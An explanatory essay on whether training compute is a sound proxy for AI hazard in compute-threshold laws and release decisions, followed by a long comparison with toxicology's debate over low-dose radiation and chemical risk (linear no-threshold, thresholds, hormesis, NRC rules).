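# Is model scale a sound proxy for hazard in AI release and regulation decisions?

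## What is model scale, and how do laws and release decisions use it?

Model scale is the size of an AI model, measured either by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or by its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Since 2023, the United States, the European Union and South Korea have all written compute thresholds into rules on advanced AI. Developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute take on extra safety duties that mostly don't apply below it.

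The lawmakers worried that a capable enough model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or that it might evade human control. Nobody can measure these capabilities before a model exists, and measuring them afterwards is slow and open to dispute. Training compute is easy to count, so it stands in for them as a proxy. This makes sense if more compute means more danger, at least roughly. Critics doubt that the two are linked closely enough to base a law on.

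### Counting parameters and operations

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, with a fixed procedure for combining them. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. One addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations in the training run.

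A rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. So for a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

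6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A thousand of them would need about 33 weeks for the run above, and longer in practice, because chips never run at full speed for months. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on the same text as that run would take an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that American states use. At the rental prices the paper assumes, which it calls optimistic, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

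FLOP is a total number of operations, like the distance a car has travelled, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. People mix the two up. For example, *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by the law firm ZwillGen, gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second, but the law's threshold is a total.

A more important ambiguity is which operations count toward the total. Most occur in pre-training, the long first run on general text. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower material and train it further on human or automated feedback. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance rests on it, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total in the cases they knew of (14% in the largest ordinary one), and because many firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so regulators would have to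 keep re-measuring. They concede that these later steps can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Legislators have mostly chosen to count more than pre-training. The EU's law includes fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data, and the European Commission (2025) devoted an annex of its guidelines for developers to the question.

### Why scale came to stand for ability

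The belief that bigger models are abler ones rests on scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error from its compute, parameters and data. The error in question is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known version in 2022, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

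loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is a minimum loss that remains at any scale. The other two shrink as the model and its data grow. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86. Multiplying its compute by ten, with parameters and data each growing about 3.2 times, lowers the loss to about 1.81. (Other researchers have since corrected the constants, but the formula's general shape has held up.) The gains get smaller, but they are regular enough for a developer to forecast them before spending the money. The same team also trained a 70-billion-parameter model that beat a 280-billion-parameter one made with about the same compute, by giving the smaller model more than four times as much text. A law that counted only parameters would have ranked the weaker model higher.

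However, a model's loss is different from its ability to do what people use it for, such as writing code or answering questions. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes compute's relation to loss as fairly smooth, but its relation to real-world capabilities as neither smooth nor easy to predict.

### GPT-2, released by size

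OpenAI used model size to guide a release as early as 2019. In February of that year it announced GPT-2, a model that continued any passage of text with unusual fluency, but withheld the full version of 1.5 billion parameters because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news articles, impersonations and spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Between releases it watched for misuse, and it shared the larger versions early with outside researchers.

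Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from different versions of GPT-2. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University had already built their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 of computing. GPT-2's training compute was on the order of 10^21 FLOP, far below every threshold now in law.

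The episode helps separate three terms that debates about AI safety often confuse. *Hazard* is a model's capacity to contribute to serious harm, whether or not the harm occurs. *Exposure* is how widely people use the model, which people use it, and under what safeguards. *Risk* is how probable and how severe the harm is, and it depends on both hazard and exposure. The full GPT-2 was the same file in February and November, so its hazard was the same, but its exposure had changed. OpenAI used size as its guide to hazard and controlled exposure by delaying the full model's release.

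### From compute to harm

A compute threshold relies on a longer chain of inference than this, and each step can fail. Training compute lowers loss, lower loss brings capabilities, some capabilities create hazard, and hazard leads to harm when combined with the wrong people or circumstances.

A given amount of training compute reduces a model's loss less when the data is poor or the methods are old. The law-journal article cites research finding that better algorithms are equivalent to a doubling of compute about every nine months, so 10^25 FLOP used this year yields a better model than 10^25 FLOP used three years ago. Loss is also an imperfect guide to capability. Heim and Koessler point to tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while, and to others on which performance jumped, or seemed to, while loss fell gradually.

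The link from capability to hazard depends on what the model is good at. A model can get much better at translation without becoming more useful to someone who wants to poison people. A small, narrow model can also be hazardous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how users of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, reversed its goal so that it searched for the most toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. The last link, from hazard to harm, depends little on the model and mostly on how many people want to do damage, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope.

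Suppose, for illustration, that each stage in this chain depends only on the one before it and correlates with it at 0.8, which would be strong by the standards of social science. The correlation between compute and hazard, three links apart, would then be 0.8^3, or about 0.51. The correlation between compute and harm, four links apart, would be about 0.41, so compute would account for only about a sixth of the variation in harm. Nobody has measured the real correlations. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". It can still be used to distinguish a model of 10^21 FLOP from one of 10^26, but it is much less useful for distinguishing two models on either side of a threshold.

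### Thresholds in law

Regulators accept compute as a crude measure because it has practical advantages that better measures lack. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud company can check it without seeing the model. A developer using a given set of methods cannot reduce compute without making the model worse, but could easily tune a model to score low on a particular test. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

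| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Other conditions | Duties it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Notify the government; report security measures and safety-test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer may rebut; Commission may add other models | Notify, evaluate, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Applies since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
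| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act; Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | As in California, broadly | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | As in California | Would add a federal definition | House discussion draft, 2026 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology and potentially broad impact on safety or rights | Assess and reduce risks, manage incidents | In force since January 2026; fines mostly deferred |

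The American order came first. President Biden signed it in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached its main threshold of 10^26, and President Trump revoked it on taking office. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary of August 2026, the first model to cross that threshold was Grok 3, released in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. By setting a lower threshold for biological models, the order's drafters acknowledged that a single number would miss tools like MegaSyn.

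The order's compute threshold remained in use after the order ended. California's legislature used it in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, which became law. The California Department of Technology currently defines the threshold as more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. New York's RAISE Act originally set its own threshold of $100 million in computing costs and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs. The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, which Illinois and the drafters of the federal bill also adopted. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) summarises all three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

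The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but kept its threshold of 10^25, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026. The article requires the Commission to change the number when technical progress makes that necessary. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, dates the start of enforcement to August 2026. Whether a model counts as general-purpose depends partly on a much lower threshold, 10^23, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Models above that threshold have documentation and transparency duties, and those above 10^25 are also presumed to belong to the class with "systemic risk".

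The Act places a model in that class because of its rank among other models, and nobody has to show that the model could do anything dangerous. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces the Act's reasoning, which is that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and that high capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The recital states the link from capability to hazard without arguing for it. A model can also enter the class through its reach in the European market, which is a measure of exposure.

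South Korea uses a compute threshold, but only as one of several conditions. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, says the law took effect on 22 January 2026 and that the ministry in charge will generally hold off on fines for at least a year. A model must exceed 10^26 FLOP, use state-of-the-art technology and carry a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The threshold may not last. In its August 2026 filing, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안*, the software industry lobby group BSA says it expects a government working group to review whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion.

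The laws differ in how they handle models that their scale thresholds misclassify. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes how an EU developer whose model is above the threshold can argue for its exclusion by showing what the model can and cannot do. The Commission can also include a model below the threshold. South Korea's extra conditions can exclude a large but harmless model, but they cannot include a small hazardous one. California's definition allows neither correction, because it classes a model as a "frontier model" solely by whether it is above 10^26. The state relies instead on a yearly review, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The statute asks the reviewers to consult the scientific literature, but the five factors it lists (consistency with other laws, comments from interested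 parties, early determination, simplicity and outside verification) do not include how well compute tracks danger.

### Filter or verdict

A threshold can act as a filter, which selects models for closer examination, or as a verdict, which alone decides what a developer may build or release. Every law in the table uses compute as a filter, and none bans a model because of its size. The 2023 order required developers to provide information. The three states require published safety plans and incident reports. The EU and South Korea also require developers to reduce the risks they find, but what a developer must do depends on the risk assessment.

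Laws that would prohibit a model because of its scale alone exist so far only as proposals. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists several, including compute ceilings above which nobody may develop or deploy a model, apart from narrow exceptions such as a multinational safety consortium. Licensing is less strict than a ceiling. Under the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, developers of lower-compute models would register and run benchmarks, while developers of higher-compute models would need a permit before training or deployment. Compute would not decide whether they received the permit, but they would be barred from proceeding without one. OpenAI used size to restrict GPT-2 temporarily, since size alone determined which versions the public had to wait for.

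Filters and ceilings need different amounts of evidence. When a filter flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on testing, but when a ceiling blocks that model, everyone loses its benefits. A filter's worse mistake is missing a hazardous model, because then nobody is obliged to examine it. Heim and Koessler use this kind of reasoning to argue that cruder measures should trigger light, reversible duties, while burdensome or irreversible ones should wait for a better measure, such as a capability threshold (a tested level of dangerous ability). They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, such as guarding the model against theft, as long as a developer can drop them if testing shows they were unnecessary.

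Their precedent for such a filter is how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk at contaminated sites. The agency first checks whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and carries out a fuller study of the potential harm only if they do.

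## How do toxicologists argue about low doses?

Before the EPA can screen a contaminated site, someone has to choose the concentration above which a contaminant deserves a closer look. That choice depends on what small doses do to people. Toxicologists mostly agree about large doses, because these make many people or laboratory animals visibly ill. They disagree about how to extend the dose-response curve (the relation between the dose of an agent and the harm or benefit that follows) down to doses at which nobody can see an effect directly. Much of the argument concerns radiation and cancer, because radiation is easy to measure and large groups of people have received known doses of it.

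### Three curves through the same point

Let R be a person's probability of harm (for example, of dying from cancer), d the dose, and R0 the probability at zero dose. For cancer, R0 is well above zero because many people get it without any exposure.

The *linear no-threshold model*, or LNT, is a straight line:

R = R0 + b × d

Each unit of dose adds the same risk, b. This includes the first unit, so no dose is free of risk. The *threshold model* keeps risk flat up to some dose d0 and lets it rise after that:

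R = R0 + b × max(0, d − d0)

The last term is zero for any dose below d0, and grows with the excess for any dose above it. Under *hormesis*, low doses are beneficial and high doses are harmful, so the curve dips below R0 before it rises. A simple formula with that shape is:

R = R0 − a × d + b × d²

Here a and b are both positive. Risk is lowest at d = a/(2b), returns to R0 at d = a/b, and keeps rising at higher doses.

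Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people die of cancer without any exposure, and that good evidence shows 100 extra deaths at a dose of 100 units. All three curves can pass through that point. The invented numbers below assume a threshold at 20 units and a hormetic curve that returns to the baseline at about 33 units.

| Dose (units) | Extra deaths per 1,000, LNT | Threshold | Hormesis |
|---|---|---|---|
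| 10 | +10 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 50 | +50 | +37.5 | +12.5 |
| 100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |

If a million people receive 10 units each, the LNT curve implies 10,000 extra deaths, the threshold curve implies none, and the hormetic curve implies 3,500 fewer deaths than with no exposure. Researchers couldn't distinguish the curves by studying 1,000 people at that dose, because chance moves the number of deaths in a group that size up or down by about 13.

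### The case for a straight line

One argument for LNT comes from the way radiation damages cells. X-rays and gamma rays knock electrons loose inside the body, and each electron leaves a track of broken molecules. Absorbed dose is measured in grays (Gy), and a cell nucleus receives very roughly one track per thousandth of a gray (1 mGy). Below that level, lowering the dose reduces the number of cells hit but not the damage to each one. If a single track can break DNA in a way the cell sometimes repairs wrongly, and a wrong repair can start a tumour, then halving the dose halves the number of tumours. If hits that start a tumour occur at an average rate of k per unit of dose, the probability of at least one at dose d is 1 − e^(−kd), which is almost exactly k × d when k × d is small.

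The argument fails if a tumour requires two separate tracks through the same cell at about the same time. The probability of that is proportional to the square of the dose, so a tenth of the dose would carry a hundredth of the risk.

Agents that don't work by single hits can still produce a straight line at low doses. Crump, Hoel, Langley and Peto explained why in *Fundamental Carcinogenic Processes and Their Implications for Low Dose Risk Assessment* (1976). People get cancer without the agent, so some process is already producing tumours. Suppose the agent adds to that same process, as if everyone already carried a background dose B. If F is the curve for the total dose, then

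extra risk = F(B + d) − F(B) ≈ (slope of F at B) × d

A short piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so the extra risk from a small dose d is nearly proportional to d, whatever the overall shape of F. For example, suppose F is the square of the total dose and B is 10. A dose of 1 then adds 121 − 100 = 21, and a dose of 0.1 adds 2.01, so a tenth of the dose has about a tenth of the effect. Even a threshold in F makes no difference if people's background dose is already above it.

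This result holds only if the agent works through the process that causes the background cancers; an agent with its own separate mechanism could still have a threshold. Even when the result holds, the straight line it implies near zero may be much shallower than one drawn down from high doses. In the example, a dose of 100 adds 12,000, or 120 per unit, while small doses add about 20 per unit, so a line drawn from the high dose would overstate the low-dose risk about sixfold.

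Differences between people also affect the dose-response curve. Suppose each person has a sharp threshold, below which the agent does nothing and above which it causes illness, but the thresholds vary with age, genes and health. If the median threshold is 100 units and 95% of people have thresholds between about 17 and 600 (a lognormal distribution), a dose of 200 makes 78% of people ill, 50 makes 22% ill, and 10 makes 0.6% ill. The population curve is smooth even though each individual's curve is a step, so a regulator can't infer from it that individuals have no thresholds. The regulator also can't use it to find a dose that is safe for everyone unless a lowest individual threshold exists and is known.

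This smoothing alone doesn't produce LNT. In the example, a dose of 1 unit would affect about one person in four million, whereas a straight line from the median would predict one in 200. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a committee of the US National Research Council combined individual differences with additivity to background and argued that many harms other than cancer might also have no threshold in a population. Rhomberg and colleagues replied in 2011 that a linear response would be the exception for such harms, because variation in thresholds produces a straight line only under special conditions. Lead is the best-known example supporting the committee's argument. Researchers have found effects on children's intelligence at progressively lower blood lead levels, and US health authorities say they know of no safe level.

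### Evidence from nuclear workers

For decades the main evidence on radiation and cancer came from survivors of the atomic bombs. *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects* of low-level radiation reports that a dose of 1 Gy raised their risk of dying from solid cancer (any cancer except those of the blood and related tissues) by 50%. But the survivors received their doses in an instant, while most people exposed at work receive a little each week for years, so their cells have time to repair damage between doses.

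The largest direct test so far is INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, analysed 309,932 people who had worn radiation badges, following them for an average of about 35 years. Of these, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancer. The researchers compared workers of the same country, sex, age, birth period, social class and length of employment who had received different doses. They ignored doses from the latest ten years, since a tumour takes time to develop and kill. The statistical model was LNT in relative form:

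death rate = baseline rate × (1 + β × cumulative dose)

They estimated β at 0.52 per Gy, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.77. For a worker with the average recorded colon dose of 20.9 mGy, this means a death rate from solid cancer about 1% above baseline.

A straight line through the full range could hide a flat stretch at the bottom, so the researchers also fitted the line to lower doses only:

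| Cumulative doses included | Increase in death rate per Gy | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| 0–400 mGy | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
| 0–200 mGy | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| 0–100 mGy | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 |
| 0–50 mGy | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 |
| 0–20 mGy | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 |

If there were a threshold at 100 mGy, the slope below it should be zero, and it isn't. Even below 50 mGy, the interval for the slope narrowly excludes zero. Below 20 mGy, the estimate is compatible with a linear no-threshold model, a threshold or hormesis. The slope seems to get steeper at low doses, whereas a threshold would flatten it, but the intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance.

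Workers with higher doses would have more cancer if they also smoked more, and the analysis did not adjust for smoking directly. So the researchers looked at chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes but low-dose radiation is not known to cause. Its estimated slope was only 0.12, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.68. Leaving out lung cancer lowered the main estimate slightly, to 0.46. These checks make smoking unlikely to explain the whole result, but they can't rule out a smaller bias, which would matter because the average effect is 1%.

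Other studies of workers broadly agree but don't narrow the range of estimates much. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, found a slope of 0.28 per sievert for all cancers except leukaemia among 167,003 British workers. (The sievert, Sv, weights absorbed dose by the type of radiation; for gamma rays and X-rays, one sievert corresponds to one gray.) That result isn't independent of INWORKS, which draws its British data from the same registry. Jacob, Rühm and colleagues (2009), in *Is cancer risk of radiation workers larger than expected?*, estimated that the risk per unit of slowly received dose was 1.21 times the risk among matched bomb survivors. The 90% interval was 0.51 to 1.90, so per unit of dose, slow exposure might do about half as much harm as the bomb survivors' exposure or nearly twice as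 much.

Radiation protection bodies have long assumed that a slow dose does less harm than a sudden one, usually about half as much. In BMJ Group's press release *Findings should inform rules on workplace protection from low-dose radiation, say researchers* (2023), the INWORKS researchers said they had found no sign of such a reduction. A possible reason, given in the 2024 review *Updated Estimates of Radiation Risk for Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease*, is that a large sudden dose kills many of the cells it damages, and a dead cell can't become a tumour, whereas a cell with milder damage survives and passes the damage on.

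### Repair, defence and thresholds

For many poisons, nobody seriously disputes that a threshold exists. When someone takes the painkiller paracetamol, for example, the liver turns a small part of the dose into a reactive compound, which a molecule called glutathione neutralises. At ordinary doses the liver has more than enough glutathione. After a large overdose the supply runs down, the compound damages liver cells, and the patient may die. Taking one tablet therefore carries far less than a hundredth of the risk of taking a hundred.

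Radiation also has threshold effects. Many cells must die at once to cause a skin burn, and losing a few does no noticeable harm. A threshold is harder to establish for cancer, which can start from one cell. Its defenders point out that ordinary metabolism damages every cell's DNA thousands of times a day, that cells repair nearly all of this damage, and that the body destroys many cells whose repairs fail. They argue that a little extra damage should make no difference.

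But efficient repair isn't enough to produce a threshold. If cells correctly repair 99.9% of the damage at every dose, the unrepaired damage still rises in proportion to dose, so the curve is still a straight line, with a lower slope. For a threshold, repair must be perfect at low doses and start to fail only at higher ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear sites, relied on this point in its 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*. The proposed rule quotes an earlier paper in which the commission's staff judged that defences against tumours are efficient but can fail, and that there is no reason to think they work differently against radiation-induced tumours than against others. The commission also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for such effects is no higher than 10 mSv.

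Opponents of LNT answer that its supporters often measure the wrong thing. *Population Studies and Molecular Mechanisms of Human Radioadaptive Capabilities*, a 2024 review, criticizes researchers for counting broken DNA strands after a low dose and reporting a health risk, although cells also break DNA strands when they switch genes on and off normally. This is a fair objection to studies that measure only broken strands, but it has less force against INWORKS, which counted deaths.

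Even when toxicologists agree that a chemical has a threshold, it is hard to locate. The traditional method uses the *no-observed-adverse-effect level*, or NOAEL, which is the highest dose tested at which researchers find no significant harm compared with an unexposed group. The NOAEL depends on which doses they tested and heavily on how many animals they used. If none of 50 rats falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be nearly 6% (with 95% confidence). If none of 10 falls ill, it could be 26%. A small study is less likely to detect harm, so it tends to give a higher NOAEL and make the chemical look safer.

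In 1984 Crump, who co-wrote the 1976 paper, proposed the *benchmark dose* as a replacement. Researchers fit a curve to the results at all doses and find the dose at which the curve reaches a chosen effect, commonly illness in 10% of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy. They use the lower confidence limit of that dose to allow for error. A larger study narrows the confidence interval and so usually raises the limit, which gives companies a reason to run good experiments.

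The benchmark dose doesn't settle how risky lower doses are. Suppose its lower limit is 25 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. A toxicologist who believes in a threshold divides this by uncertainty factors, commonly 100 in total, and calls 0.25 mg safe. A toxicologist who believes in LNT draws a straight line from that limit to zero. That line gives 0.25 mg a risk of one in a thousand, far above the one in a million that regulators often treat as negligible.

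An animal experiment in the 1970s suggests that neither view is necessarily right in general. The US National Center for Toxicological Research gave more than 24,000 mice various doses of a carcinogen, 2-acetylaminofluorene. Liver tumours increased roughly linearly with dose, while bladder tumours stayed rare at the lower doses and then increased steeply. The shape of the curve depended on the organ, even within the same strain of mouse.

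### Hormesis and its critics

Southam and Ehrlich introduced the word *hormesis* in 1943, after finding that a red cedar extract stopped fungi from growing at high concentrations but made them grow faster at low ones. The effect is usually explained as overcompensation, with exercise as the familiar comparison: a small injury triggers repair and defence, which do slightly more than undo the injury.

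Edward Calabrese and Linda Baldwin, toxicologists at the University of Massachusetts, did most to revive the idea of hormesis. For *The Frequency of U-Shaped Dose Responses in the Toxicological Literature* (2001), they screened 20,285 articles for experiments that could have revealed it. An experiment had to establish the highest dose with no observed adverse effect (the NOAEL), include at least two doses below it, and measure something that could go up as well as down. Only 195 articles qualified. They contained 668 dose-response curves, and 245 of these (37%) met the paper's criteria for hormesis.

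Calabrese and Baldwin also looked at the 1,089 individual doses below the NOAEL. At 80% of these doses, the treated group didn't differ from the controls, as expected if there is a threshold. It differed in the hormetic direction at 19.5% and in the harmful direction at 0.6%. They argued that chance would have produced similar numbers in each direction. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a dose that causes significant harm is usually, by definition, above the NOAEL, so their selection rule had removed most of the harmful results before they counted. Still, 19.5% is more than chance alone should produce, which suggests that some of the hormetic curves are real.

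It is harder to say how common such curves are outside the 1% of articles that qualified. Experimenters who test several very low doses may do so because they expect an effect at those doses. In *Hormesis and Its Place in Nonmonotonic Dose-Response Relationships*, Mushak (2007) objected that the field lacked experiments designed specifically to test for hormesis.

Critics also dispute whether the measured effects are beneficial. The surveys covered outcomes such as growth, cell division and enzyme activity, and an increase in these is often not a benefit. Faster cell division, for example, can be a step towards cancer. Calabrese and Baldwin accept part of this criticism, and have argued that toxicologists should define hormesis by the shape of the dose-response curve and decide separately whether the effect is beneficial. Under that definition, even a high count of hormetic curves can't show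 that low doses are good for people.

A real benefit to one organ can come with harm to another. Light drinkers have less heart disease than abstainers in many surveys (partly because some people abstain after falling ill), but even light drinking raises the risk of breast cancer. *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions* (Thayer et al., 2005) adds that people differ in susceptibility and are already exposed to many chemicals at once. A dose that helps a healthy adult might harm a child, or might push someone with other exposures past the dose at which risk is lowest. The paper concludes that regulators shouldn't permit more pollution because of a possible benefit.

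For radiation in particular, the human evidence is thin. The review *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes studies that found less cancer in regions with more natural radiation, but those regions tend to be at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. The review also describes a report of low cancer mortality around the Japanese spa of Misasa, where the water releases radon, a radioactive gas. Six years after that report, researchers grouped Misasa's inhabitants by the radon level in their homes and found no difference in cancer deaths between the groups.

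### Why more data seldom settles it

Radiation researchers often repeat an illustration from *Cancer Risks Attributable to Low Doses of Ionizing Radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003). If 500 people are enough to measure the effect of 1,000 mSv, then 100 mSv needs 50,000 people and 10 mSv needs 5 million, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the dose. *CT Scans and Cancer Risks*, a more recent review, applies the same rule but starts from 1,000 people, which gives 10 million for 10 mSv.

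The rule follows from comparing the extra deaths with the variation due to chance. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancer anyway. In a group of N people that makes 0.2 × N deaths, and chance moves the number by about 0.4 × √N. Suppose radiation adds deaths at 5.5% per sievert, a standard coefficient of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends dose limits worldwide. The extra deaths come to 0.055 × d × N, so

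extra deaths ÷ chance variation ≈ 0.14 × d × √N

If extra deaths are proportional to dose, a study at a tenth of the dose needs a hundred times as many people to detect them equally well. At a dose of 1,000 mSv, the exposed group and an unexposed group of equal size each need about 420 people for the extra deaths to be twice the chance variation. At 10 mSv, each group needs about 4.2 million.

People commonly get doses of 1 to 10 mSv from natural background radiation and medical scans. *Effective dose in medicine*, a review of how doctors use dose estimates, says that determining the shape of the dose-response curve at these doses would require studying tens of millions of people with known doses, along with matched controls.

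Even a study of that size might fail. At 10 mSv the extra deaths would raise the total by less than 0.3%. If the exposed group smoked very slightly more than the controls, or had slightly worse doctors, the resulting difference could be just as large, and adding people wouldn't remove that bias. INWORKS could detect an effect with only 310,000 workers because some of them had accumulated hundreds of milligrays. The 1995 review *Hazards of ionising radiation* concluded that the evidence supported LNT down to about 10 mGy, based on cancers in children whose mothers had been irradiated during pregnancy, though its author admitted that others might not share this reading. The same author thought that observations of people could never show whether repair cancels the effect of tiny doses.

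Knowing how a chemical causes cancer can sometimes settle a dispute that counting cancers cannot. Chloroform, a by-product of chlorinating drinking water, causes tumours in rodents, apparently only at doses that kill cells and force the tissue to regrow. The EPA's own scientists accepted this, but in 1998 the agency still set its health goal for chloroform in drinking water at zero, as it normally did for carcinogens. A federal appeals court struck down the goal in 2000 because the agency had not used the best available science, as the law required. The EPA's general guidelines of 2005 extrapolate risk to low doses in a straight line when a carcinogen damages DNA directly or when nobody knows how it works, and allow a different curve when there is good evidence for one. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is thus partly a scientific finding and partly a rule that puts the burden of proof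 on those who argue for a different curve.

### The American dispute over LNT

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted LNT on similar terms. When it last overhauled its radiation standards, in 1991, it said nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer or, if they do, whether the effect is linear. It chose LNT as a matter of policy because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. It derived the duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA) from LNT. Sites that use radioactive material, including power plants and hospitals, must keep doses below fixed limits and make reasonable efforts to reduce them further. The main limit for workers is 5 rem (50 mSv) a year.

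In 2015 the commission received three petitions to drop LNT, largely on the grounds that low doses are good for people (hormesis). The petitioners wanted a limit of 10 rem a year for both workers and the general public, with no special protection for pregnant women and children. The commission refused in 2021, saying there was no compelling evidence for hormesis and no support from any authoritative scientific body.

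President Trump reopened the question in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order said that models without a safe threshold "lack sound scientific basis" and lead to irrational results, such as protecting people against radiation below natural levels. It told the commission to reconsider both LNT and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits below which a site would have no further duty to reduce doses. At the commission's public meeting that July, some experts called LNT inappropriate for low doses while others thought recent research supported it, according to FYI, a science policy newsletter of the American Institute of Physics.

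In its proposed rule, published on 15 July 2026, the commission kept the linear model, calling it the most appropriate one available, and found no scientific basis for a fixed safe limit for cancer. It accepted the criticisms that the margin of error at very low doses includes no effect and that cells respond to damage in ways the linear model leaves out. But it found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. It also noted that thresholds can turn out to be wrong. The ICRP now puts the threshold for cataracts at 0.5 Gy, lower than researchers used to think, and some evidence suggests there may be none.

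The proposal would replace ALARA with what the commission calls a graded approach. The commission argues that inspectors and companies have come to read "reasonably achievable" as "possible", and that sites spend heavily to avoid trivial doses. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) describes the new steps: above 0.1 rem a year a worker must receive training, above 0.5 rem the employer must monitor individual doses, and 5 rem remains the limit. An employer could decline further protection by showing that it costs too much, for example more than $5,200 for each rem avoided.

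That price depends on LNT. At the ICRP's risk estimate of 5.5% per sievert, one rem adds a cancer risk of about 0.00055, so $5,200 per rem is roughly $9.5 million per cancer avoided. A single price makes sense only if each rem does the same harm whether a worker has already received four rem that year or none. If there were a threshold, avoiding the first few rem would be worth nothing and avoiding later ones would be worth more.

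The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accepts the commission's view of the science but opposes the change. Its *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* argues that ALARA follows from LNT, because if every dose carries some risk, there is always some reason to reduce it. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, had complained earlier that ALARA in practice meant minimising doses whatever the cost. Both positions are compatible with the same curve. They differ on how much money a very small and uncertain risk is worth. The sums are modest. The commission's draft analysis estimates that the whole rule would save industry about $9.5 million a year.

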